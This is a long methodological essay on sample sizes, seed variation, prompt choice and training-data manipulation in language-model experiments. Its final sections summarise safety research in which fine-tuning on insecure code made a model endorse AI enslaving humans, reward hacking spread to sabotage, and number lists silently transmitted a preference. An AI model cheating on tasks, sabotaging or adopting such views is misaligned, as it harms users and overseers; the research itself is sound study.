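Suppose a researcher wants to measure flattery. She writes 50 prompts in which a user shows the model a poem, has one model answer each prompt 200 times, and scores every reply from 1 to 5. The average of these 10,000 scores could have been different for three reasons. The model picks tokens at random, so another batch of runs would score slightly differently. Some poems attract more flattery than others, so a different set of prompts could change the average. And another model, or the same model trained again with a new training seed, might flatter more or less.

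Write s_run, s_item and s_model for the standard deviations from these sources. For M models, I items (here, prompts) and K runs of each model on each item, the variance of the average score is

s_model²/M + s_item²/I + s_run²/(M I K)

Say that s_model is 0.10 points, s_item 0.30 and s_run 0.50. With one model, 50 items and 200 runs each, the three terms are 0.01, 0.0018 and 0.000025. The claim she wants to make determines which of them she has to include:

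| What the claim is about | Sources of variation that count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| This model on these 50 prompts | Runs | 0.005 |
| This model on prompts of this kind | Runs and items | 0.043 |
| Models of this kind on prompts of this kind | Runs, items and models | 0.11 |

The last error is more than 20 times the first, although the data are the same. Doing a million runs instead of 10,000 would hardly change the second and third errors. But if she spread the same 10,000 runs over ten models and 1,000 prompts, with one run for each combination, the error for the broadest claim would fall from 0.11 to 0.033.

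The formula assumes that if a poem attracts extra flattery from one model, it attracts the same extra amount from the others. Otherwise there is a fourth term, which shrinks as M × I grows. A bigger problem is that her 10,000 scores contain no information about s_model. I made up the figure of 0.10, and she would have to estimate the real value from experiments with more than one model.

Sometimes a researcher needs only the narrower claims about a single model. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about that model, and it already has the whole population of interest.

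### Leaf bags and test words

Ecologists make a similar mistake with samples from one place. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, imagines an experimenter testing whether maple leaves rot at different rates in one metre of water and in ten. The experimenter puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. If the two sets differ significantly, the experimenter has shown that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert's term for treating the bags as repeated tests of depth is pseudoreplication. He found the error in 27 per cent of 176 experimental studies, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistics to test for effects.

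Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units. A model's runs are like the bags. Ten thousand runs can measure one model very precisely, but for a claim about models in general, the sample size is still one.

Psychologists who study language have had the same trouble with their materials. Suppose a hundred people read twenty nouns faster than twenty verbs. A test that allows only for differences between people may show convincingly that they read these nouns faster than these verbs, even if the cause is two or three awkward verbs on the list. Testing more people won't help, because they all read the same verbs. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about a whole language from such tests. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect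 fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, false positives were at least ten times as common as the tests were supposed to allow. Researchers on language models are especially prone to this mistake, because rerunning a prompt takes much less effort than writing a good new one.

### How many runs are worth having

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unwritten set of possible questions. In one example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking it six times reduces the variance by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from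 the choice of questions.

Miller also warns against pooling all the answers and treating each as an independent observation. The ecologist Hurlbert calls this sacrificial pseudoreplication, because the experimenter has genuine replicates but throws away the information about which sample came from which. Questions can also be related to each other. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference between two models four times out of five.

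Extra runs are more useful in comparisons. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so sampling noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sampling noise usually exceeded noise from the questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points to give a significant result if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one run per problem. With pairing and enough runs to average out the sampling noise, 2 to 4 points are enough. The same applies to comparing one model with and without a treatment, if both conditions use the same prompts. In that case, s_item is the variation in the treatment's effect from prompt to prompt, which may be much smaller than the variation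 in scores.

People remember their earlier answers, so a psychologist usually has to work with a single answer from each person, which mixes settled opinion with momentary chance. A researcher can separate the two in a model by asking it the same question in two hundred fresh runs.

More recent work adds the prompt's wording as a source of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance in a model's scores into item difficulty, phrasing, and differences between runs. However, it runs each phrasing only once, so it can't separate the last two and has to assume that run-to-run noise is negligible at near-deterministic settings. This assumption looks optimistic for models on a busy server, given the 80 versions of Richard Feynman's life that one model wrote at temperature zero.

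### The same recipe with another seed

Estimating s_model requires training a model more than once. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started from the same general-purpose weights 100 times and further trained BERT, an early language model that classifies text instead of writing it, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final component.

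All 100 versions of BERT scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but some versions answered every time that it did, while the best version got 66.2 per cent of these questions right. A researcher with only one version might have concluded that BERT couldn't tell a subject from an object, or that it usually could, depending on which version she had.

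*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 versions as falling into two groups, one that used syntax and one that relied mostly on which words the sentences had in common. Both strategies work well on ordinary examples, so the training data did little to favour either, and small chance differences in training could determine which one a version learned. Training each model from scratch adds further variation. On similar trick questions, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of models agreed on 88 per cent of answers when they shared their general-purpose training and on 82 per cent when that training had also used different seeds.

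*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten training runs of language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was much the same across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, where training had been unstable at times. Individual answers were less consistent. Agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two models would agree on a quarter of four-option questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62 per cent, so they can have nearly the same score and still answer more than a third of the questions differently.

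Changing the seed can affect some measures much more than others, even within one experiment. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a model trained three times to reason in Greek, with only the seed changed. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, at similar length, but the proportion of replies that never gave the answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 per cent. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, though this is a rough estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is right, the experiment would need about 11 seeds in each condition to establish its largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect half that size.

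*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of a first stage of training on artificial sequences. This stage raised the average score on a set of benchmarks by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds. Its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so an experiment with only one seed could have found either a decline or an improvement in grammar.

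The formula therefore has no single correct value for s_model, which is small for behaviour that the training data strongly favour and large for behaviour that they leave open. This is a problem for research on blackmail or sabotage, because few training examples are likely to settle what a model should do in such unusual situations.

Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again after a period of divergence, while the smaller ones did not. The probabilities were less consistent for rare words and content words, such as nouns, than for common and grammatical words. But Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the compute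 required, so s_model is mostly a guess for the biggest models today, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the data does not avoid the expense of training several models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that varying either one alone produced about 90 per cent as much spread in prediction error as varying both, though each figure comes from only five models. A more practical option is to check a finding on small models that somebody else has already trained with several seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does this with nine versions of the smallest Pythia model, after a main analysis that used one model at each of two sizes.

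### Whether different developers supply different subjects

A researcher who can't retrain a model may test ten models from different companies instead. This is better than testing one, but the companies train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models may share quirks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, while random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Among 349 models on another, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities. A Google model and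 one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract people as well as models, and if the answer key is mistaken, the best models will all be marked wrong on the same question. Comparing the models with random choice therefore overstates how much they have in common. But the questions don't easily explain the effects of company and architecture, since every model faced the same ones.

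Correlation reduces what each extra model is worth. If r is the correlation between any two models' scores, measured against the whole population she wants to describe, M models carry as much information as

M / [1 + (M − 1) r]

independent ones. With r at 0.4, ten models are worth about 2.2, and a thousand are still worth less than 2.5. (Kim and colleagues' agreement rates are a different measure and can't stand in for r.) *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which concerns models that rate school lessons, proposes trying every model with every prompt on every item. An analyst can then separate the errors that depend on the choice of model or prompt from those that all the combinations share. Adding more models of the same kind will not reduce the shared errors.

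Models differ on some questions of value. In the distributive justice experiment by Deck and colleagues, groups of agents built on Chinese models agreed to maximise the income of the worst-off in 14 of 33 cases, and groups built on American models in 4 of 33. This is good evidence that these particular models differ. For a claim about Chinese and American models in general, the sample size is the number of models from each country, not the number of groups.

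### Conversations and characters as subjects

So far I have counted sets of weights, but I defined the subject earlier as a trained model together with its text. What the researcher should count depends on her claim. If it is about how training affects behaviour, she needs several sets of weights. If it is about what one model does in a given situation, each fresh run is a separate observation. Replies within one conversation are not separate observations, because the earlier replies are part of the input for each later one. Where agents deliberate together, as in Deck and colleagues' study, each group counts as one observation, as it did in the original experiment with students.

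Many studies instead count characters as participants. The researcher tells the model that it is a retired nurse from Ohio, then a student in Lisbon, and so on until she has 1,000 characters. In the variance formula, these are 1,000 items. M is still 1, and any peculiarity of the model can affect every character.

These characters may be more useful for predicting what people would do, if the model has learned how nurses and students differ. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried this with four classic experiments. Simulated participants reproduced the main findings of three, including Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, in which many people guess a quantity and their errors tend to cancel out. Some models, including GPT-4, answered too accurately for the experiment to show errors cancelling.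 Aher and colleagues call this excess accuracy "hyper-accuracy distortion".

A common complaint about AI samples is that they vary too little. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, 29 of 33 AI groups and 23 of 34 student groups settled on the same principle, to maximise average income with a guaranteed minimum. The gap is only about twice its standard error, but the individual agents' rankings also converged more strongly than the students'. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

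The researcher can try to add variety, but she then decides how much her participants disagree. When Deck and colleagues wrote the characters in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the popular principle and 4 reached no agreement. In Spanish, 17 chose it and 15 reached no agreement, which is more disagreement than among the students. A researcher who wanted her agents to look as varied as people could probably find a language or temperature that matched the human figure, but the match would be weak evidence that the agents disagreed for the same reasons people do.

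### When another run costs almost nothing

In an experiment on people, the cost of recruiting them limits how small an effect can reach statistical significance. When rates are near 50 per cent, a difference between two conditions has to be about 4.4 percentage points to be significant with 1,000 runs in each, but only 0.14 points with a million. Almost any change to a prompt, even an extra comma, alters the token probabilities slightly, so its effect is hardly ever exactly zero and will eventually become significant if a researcher keeps adding runs.

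She should therefore decide before she starts how large an effect would matter, and report the size of the effect she finds with its margin of error. It also helps to measure how much the results vary with harmless changes to the prompt. If rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning moves the blackmail rate by 3 points in either direction, she has little reason to attribute a 1-point rise to the threat she added.

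Because each run costs little, a researcher can also easily search for a favourable prompt. If a threat has no effect on average, but its effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points, a researcher who tries 20 wordings and keeps the best can expect an effect of about 9 points. With 10,000 runs in each condition, that effect is 13 times its standard error.

Repeating the experiment with the same prompt won't expose the problem. A psychologist who searches through 20 questionnaires for a significant result will often find a fluke, which should disappear when someone repeats the study with new people. But the 9-point effect will come back whenever anyone reruns that prompt, because the prompt really does produce it. Only new wordings can show that it doesn't generalise. Deck and colleagues use "translation hacking" for a related practice, in which researchers who adapt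 a human experiment for AI agents tune the design until they get the outcome they want.

The simplest remedy is to settle on the prompts in advance. A researcher who needs to experiment with wording first can use one set of prompts for that and test her claim on another, untouched set. Better still, she can write many versions, run them all and report the average and the spread. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the versions to share the same task, inserted material, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, because otherwise they may measure different things. Averaging over such versions reduces the error due to wording. If she uses only one temperature, model and scoring method, more runs can't reduce the error due to those choices, so she has to repeat the experiment with other choices or report how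 far the result depends on them.

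## Changing what a model learned from

The experiments so far all start from a finished model, but a researcher can also vary how a model is trained. In the formula weights = g(training data, training seed, training procedure), she can change the data and hold the other two fixed. She trains one model on a large body of text and another on the same text with one kind of sentence removed, replaced or added, then compares how the two behave. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) calls this controlled rearing, a term biologists use for raising animals in surroundings the experimenter has chosen.

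### What nobody may do to a child

Researchers are not allowed to raise children without a language to test whether people have to learn one early in life to learn it well, so psychologists study children to whom something similar has happened. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Korean-born children adopted by French families. They no longer recognised Korean, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. But these children also got new parents and a new country, and perhaps a reason not to think about the old one, so losing contact with Korean was only one of many changes.

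Smaller questions are no easier to study in people. A linguist who wants to know how children learn that "one hour was lasted by the meeting" is bad English can't control what a child hears for five years. She can teach people an invented language in the laboratory, but Leong and Linzen (2024) point out in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* that such languages often have fewer than 50 words, and that learning one may not use the same abilities as learning a first language.

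Animals allow more control than people do. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience*, published in 2013, the psychologist Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and moved them to chambers where screens displayed a single virtual object, turning through a narrow range of angles. A week later, the chicks could generally recognise the object from angles they had never seen. Wood controlled every object the chicks saw, but he did so by keeping their surroundings very bare. No experimenter could raise a chick in an ordinary farmyard that lacked only round objects, but an experimenter can make the equivalent change to a language model's training data by deleting lines from a file.

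### A beautiful five days

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days". The second phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective normally comes after the number. Misra and Mahowald asked how a model learns that the phrase is good English when similar phrases are rare in its training data.

They used a collection of 100 million words, roughly what a person might hear while growing up. A search program found 2,448 examples of the construction among 11.5 million sentences and other utterances, or about 0.02 per cent. They trained some models on the full collection and others on a version without those examples. To keep the amount of text equal, they repeated some of the remaining sentences.

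The test used 2,027 sentences that human raters had clearly accepted. Each sentence competed with four damaged versions, which for "a beautiful five days" would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model passed an item if it scored the good version above all four. The score for a phrase C was

score(C) = (1/|C|) ln[ p(C | preceding words) / u(C) ]

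where |C| is the length of the phrase, p is the probability from the model and u is the probability based only on how common each word is in the training text. Dividing by u matters here because removing sentences changes how common some words are, and without this correction the change could look like a loss of grammar.

Models trained on the full text passed about 70 per cent of the items, and models trained on text without the construction still passed 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, treating the four comparisons as four coin tosses. That is too low, because all four comparisons involve the same good version, and a model that scored the five versions at random would score the good one highest a fifth of the time. The 47 per cent is a strong result even against a chance rate of 20 per cent. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words passed none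 of the items.

Misra and Mahowald tested whether a model would pick up any word order this easily by replacing the 2,448 examples with ungrammatical ones made from the same words. Models trained on phrases like "five beautiful a days" passed only 37 per cent of the tests on that order. The same models passed about 43 per cent of the tests on the real construction, which they had never been trained on. So something else in ordinary English must help models learn the real construction but not the scrambled one.

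The search program may also have missed some examples. In the last batch that Misra and Mahowald checked by hand, it found 17 of 18. They therefore assumed it had missed 300, which they considered a cautious figure, and simulated the leak by adding 300 scrambled phrases to the training text. This barely improved the models' performance on the scrambled order, so a leak of 300 real examples probably can't explain the 47 per cent.

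To find out where the knowledge came from, they trained further models without the construction and without one of its possible relatives:

| Also removed | Number in the corpus | Effect on the score of unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases such as "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| Those, and sentences such as "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
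| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text, as a control | 571,874 | Small drop |

The random removal is the most important control in the experiment. It removed as much text as the largest of the other cuts but did less damage than the cuts with a large effect, so a shortage of text alone cannot explain those effects. Like "a beautiful five days", the phrases "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" treat several things as a single quantity. A model trained without such phrases has less evidence that "a" can come before a plural.

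The fourth row has a more ordinary explanation. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which by itself makes "a beautiful five days" more likely than "a five beautiful days". This helps account for one of the four comparisons but does not easily explain why a model would favor including the article at all. The construction therefore seems to depend on both a grammatical pattern and how often words appear in a given order.

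The models that had never seen the construction also matched some finer human preferences. They rated phrases like "a blue five pencils" as less acceptable, as people do, presumably because "blue" describes each pencil and not the group. In a final experiment, models trained on 1,224 varied examples generally did better on new ones than models trained on 1,224 repetitive examples. Misra and Mahowald averaged all these results over three training seeds.

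### Looking for the evidence that remains

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) extended the method to many rules of grammar in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*. They removed the direct evidence for one rule at a time from the training text, and compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. Transformers predicted text better, but both kinds did surprisingly well on the grammar they had never directly seen.

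An experiment like this shows that the remaining text must contain indirect evidence, but not where it is. Misra and Mahowald had to guess which relatives mattered. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead let a calculation propose the candidates and then tested them by retraining. The calculation uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one sentence had been missing from its training:

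f(without sentence i) − f(with it) ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here f measures how bad the model is at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, and N is the number of training sentences. The list g_i shows how the model's error on sentence i changes with a small change in each weight, and q shows the same for f. H describes how sharply the training error curves, which determines how far the weights would move. If g_i and q point the same way, learning sentence i also improves the model's grammar. The formula is only a rough approximation for a real network, so retraining is an essential check.

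Dai and colleagues studied 15 phenomena. For each one, they set aside the direct evidence, picked the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and trained a new model without them. The new model had the same starting weights and read the remaining sentences in the same order. They trained a control model without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and with similarly common words. They repeated this with five sets of starting weights.

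In every case, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon reduced accuracy by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon but only 0.3 points on others. One test checks whether the model correctly links "themselves" to the patients rather than the couch in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same pronoun but no distracting words between it and the noun it refers to.

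For five phenomena with enough direct evidence, Dai and colleagues also tried removing 60,000 sentences of it, which did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. Plenty of direct examples remained in the text, so this doesn't show that examples of a rule hardly matter. The largest losses also tended to occur where the original model had barely learned the rule. In one case, its accuracy was 31 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The models were tested on new sentences, but these came from the same templates as the sentences used to find the influential text, so some of the loss may concern the templates more than the grammar.

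In a long-running dispute, many linguists have argued that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. For example, a child has to learn to turn "The man who did read the book will leave" into "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and not to move "did" to the front just because it comes first. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested this argument in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* by training models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, about what a child hears by the age of five. One version of the text contained the rare sentences that show which rule is right, and the other did not.

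The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which the transformer preferred the grammatical member. Guessing would score 50.

| Rule | 10 million words, evidence removed | 10 million words, evidence present | 50 million words, evidence removed | 50 million words, evidence present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a question word can come from | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Forming yes/no questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
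| What "himself" and "herself" refer to | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 |

Yang and colleagues rightly emphasise that models trained without the direct evidence did better than chance on all four rules, but 52.8 per cent is far below the score of a model that knew what "himself" refers to. The scores for yes/no questions did not improve as the text grew, whereas children apply that rule consistently before they are five. The deciding sentences had no consistent effect, perhaps only because they were too rare to help. They made up about 0.2 per cent of the text for questions and 0.07 per cent for the pronouns. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that nobody could learn anything about these rules without inborn grammar, but it doesn't show that a general learner would reach a child's level from the same text.

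The last row shows how removing evidence can change other things about the training text. Models did better on "wanna" when trained without the evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the filter removed many ordinary questions, so "wanna" appeared in a larger share of those left. The filter for yes/no questions also tended to remove long, complicated sentences, which may have made the rest of the text easier to learn from.

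### Separating two causes that go together

Leong and Linzen used retraining to separate two explanations for why English speakers reject some passive sentences. Speakers reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting" but accept "the editor was defenestrated by the writer", although they have probably never heard either. One explanation is that people hear "last" often in the active voice and almost never in the passive, and conclude that the passive is wrong. The other is that the passive suits verbs that describe something happening to somebody, and nothing happens to an hour when a meeting lasts that long. Verbs that don't fit this description are also rare in the passive, so frequency and meaning usually predict the same judgments in ordinary speech.

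Leong and Linzen first checked that models trained on 100 million words resembled people in how far a sentence's score fell when they changed it from active to passive. For their 28 verbs, the drops in models and people correlated at about 0.9.

They then changed how often verbs appeared in the passive. In the original text, "drop" appeared in 3,279 active sentences with an object and in 1,146 passive ones. They deleted nearly all the passives, leaving 3,253 active sentences and 18 passive ones, which gave "drop" the same ratio of active to passive sentences as "last". They made 12 such changes with different pairs of verbs and trained five models on each altered text. The altered verb became less acceptable in the passive every time, while other verbs stayed much the same. But it seldom became as unacceptable as the verb whose ratio it had been given, so the ratio can't be the only thing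 that affects the models.

To change the meanings of "last", "cost" and "resemble", the researchers substituted them for verbs like "drop" in active sentences in the model's training text. In one altered sentence, a pilot worried about a damaged plane "lasted" a bomb into the water. The passives of "cost" and "resemble" became more acceptable to the model, but those of "last" did not, probably because most uses of "last" have no object, as in "expect it to last", and the researchers left these unchanged. Even the stronger version of the change altered only about 9 per cent of the uses of "last", compared with 37 per cent for "cost" and 46 per cent for "resemble".

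Inventing a verb avoids that problem, because the experimenter controls every sentence that contains it. Leong and Linzen used another language model to write active-voice sentences with a new verb, then included between 0 and 2,000 of them in the training text. The more of these sentences the training text contained, the less acceptable the verb's passive became to the trained models, which supports the frequency explanation.

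The evidence on meaning from this experiment is much less clear. If the explanation were right, the passive should have sounded better when the new verb described drastic acts such as robbing a shop. In the detailed results, it sounded slightly worse (p = 0.049). The paper still counts this as support, and its general discussion describes the effect in the opposite direction. The models that learned the verb from drastic sentences were also tested on drastic sentences, which were longer on average, so the training and the test changed together. The evidence for meaning therefore comes mainly from "cost" and "resemble".

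### Growing up with one language or two

Adults usually find a new language harder to learn than children do, but they rarely forget their first one completely. Some scholars think the brain becomes less flexible on a biological timetable. Others think learning causes the change, because a network that has learned one language becomes less able to adjust. Constantinescu and colleagues tested the second idea by training models on the same text on different schedules. Some models trained on German or Finnish mixed with English from the start, while others trained on only German or Finnish, then only English. Each language supplied 600 million tokens, which the models trained on six times.

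Models that started English late did about as well at it as models that had read both languages from the beginning, and often slightly better. Models that read English first rapidly forgot nearly all of it once they switched to German or Finnish. Humans show the opposite pattern in both respects. Going through each language 48 times instead of six did not make the results human-like, although that test had only one run of each kind.

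Constantinescu and colleagues then made the models less flexible after the first language by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total error = error on the second language + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the weights move away from their values at the end of training on the first language, and it is larger for weights that mattered more for that language. With the penalty, the models kept much of their first language and learned the second one badly, as human adults tend to do.

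This is good evidence against the claim that any successful learner must lose flexibility through learning, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it. It is much weaker evidence that human brains follow a biological timetable. The penalty was designed to protect old knowledge by limiting new learning, and Constantinescu and colleagues set its strength, λ, to balance the two languages, so the human-like pattern was largely built in. They note that much smaller networks lost flexibility in earlier research, and suggest that their own models may have had spare capacity.

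A retrained model can thus show that a kind of learning is possible, but researchers still have to check whether children learn that way. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, propose using models as biologists use laboratory animals, to find out which experiments on people are worth doing. They take models trained on speech to children, teach them an invented verb in one sentence, such as "She pilked the ball to mommy", and test whether the models accept "pilked mommy the ball". By trying every combination of the sentence's features, they derive two predictions about how its wording affects children's use of a new verb. A laboratory could test these two predictions on toddlers, but not every version of the sentence.

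### Teaching a model to behave badly

AI safety researchers use the same logic to learn what kind of training text makes a model dangerous. Most of their experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was paired with a reply containing code with a security hole that the reply did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they call misaligned, including answers that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

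Two control data sets help narrow down the cause. In one, the requests were similar but the code was secure, and the model did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the change. In the other, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on computer security. That model did not become misaligned either, so the insecure code alone can't explain the result. The change depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it and didn't know it was insecure.

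Betley and colleagues suggest that intention matters, because a model that learns to deceive users about code may also learn to act like the sort of character who would. This is plausible, though the control changes the wording of the request as well as the intention behind the reply. A later experiment at Anthropic supports the general idea. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also from 2025, reports that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

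Text can teach a model a trait without having any visible connection to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, also from 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent. Numbers from a model without that instruction had no such effect.

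Cloud and colleagues found that the numbers generally passed on the preference for owls only when the model fine-tuned on them had the same base as the model that generated them. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden code for owls that any model could learn. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if two models start from the same weights, training one of them a small step towards the other's output moves it towards the other model in general, whatever the output is about.

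This complicates controlled rearing, because researchers often get a language model to write the training text. If a copy of the subject writes both versions under different instructions, the versions may differ in ways that no filter or human reader can detect. Leong and Linzen's new verb probably avoids this problem, because GPT-4o wrote the sentences and the subjects were small models that started from random weights. A researcher who wants to be sure can have an unrelated model write the text, as Cloud and colleagues' control suggests.

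Fine-tuning can't show what a model would be like if it had never read about something. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues instead trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text containing different amounts of discussion of AI. They were concerned that models read many stories and essays about treacherous machines and may learn to behave like them. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45 per cent to 9. The differences shrank but did not vanish after the later training that turns models into assistants.

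This is closer to controlled rearing than fine-tuning is, because the models' original training included different writing about AI. However, the strongest result came from adding favourable stories, and a model can learn to pick the approved answer to a question about a hypothetical AI without acting accordingly in a long task with real tools. The experiment gives good reason to think that writing about AI affects how models answer such questions, but it is less certain how much such writing affects their conduct as agents.

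### How much the two models really have in common

A controlled-rearing experiment is convincing only if the two bodies of text differ in the way the researcher intends. Filters are a weak point. Leong and Linzen's filter missed 24 of 500 passives that the researchers had found by another method. At that rate, a filter applied to 10,000 passives would leave about 480 in the text, probably the more complicated ones. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how much direct evidence their filter had missed. Misra and Mahowald deliberately introduced a leak and measured its effect, which seems better than hoping that a filter is perfect, and other researchers could easily do the same.

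The researcher also has to decide whether to replace the sentences she removes. If she doesn't, one model is trained on less text than the other. If she fills the gap by repeating other sentences, those sentences become more common. Neither is likely to matter much when she removes a few thousand sentences, but either may when she removes half a million. A model trained with the same amount of random text removed is a good control for the amount, but not for the style. If the target sentences are longer or more formal than average, the random ones need to be too. Dai and colleagues matched their random sentences to the target ones for length and common words.

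Even with the same seed, the two models will drift apart for reasons other than the treatment, because once one sentence is missing, every later adjustment is slightly different. Since changing the seed can produce quite different models, as it did with BERT, a difference between one pair is weak evidence. Five pairs provide much better evidence, but if the treatment had no effect, all five would still differ in the predicted direction one time in 32 by chance. This is why Dai and colleagues could not report a p-value below 1/32 for any single phenomenon.

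Training several pairs of models takes a lot of processor time. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models, each with 67 million weights, in about 5,700 hours of processor time, or 21 hours per model. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a model with 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much text would take about 10,000 times as long, or 210,000 hours. That model would still be small by the standards of the leading companies, and repeating the whole study at that size would take 57 million hours.

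Much of this research relies on small models or on fine-tuning, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to the most capable systems. Dai and colleagues cite one study in which training data affected small and large models in similar ways, and another in which the text that most influenced larger models shared fewer words with the test. The second finding suggests that a large model might learn more about a missing construction from loosely related ones than a small model does, which would make filtering less effective as models grow. Fine-tuning avoids the problem of size, and Betley and colleagues used it on one of the leading models of the time. But that model had already been trained on text about hackers, villains and rogue computers, and the insecure code may have had its effect only because of that. Testing this would require fine-tuning two large models, only one of which had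 been trained on such text.

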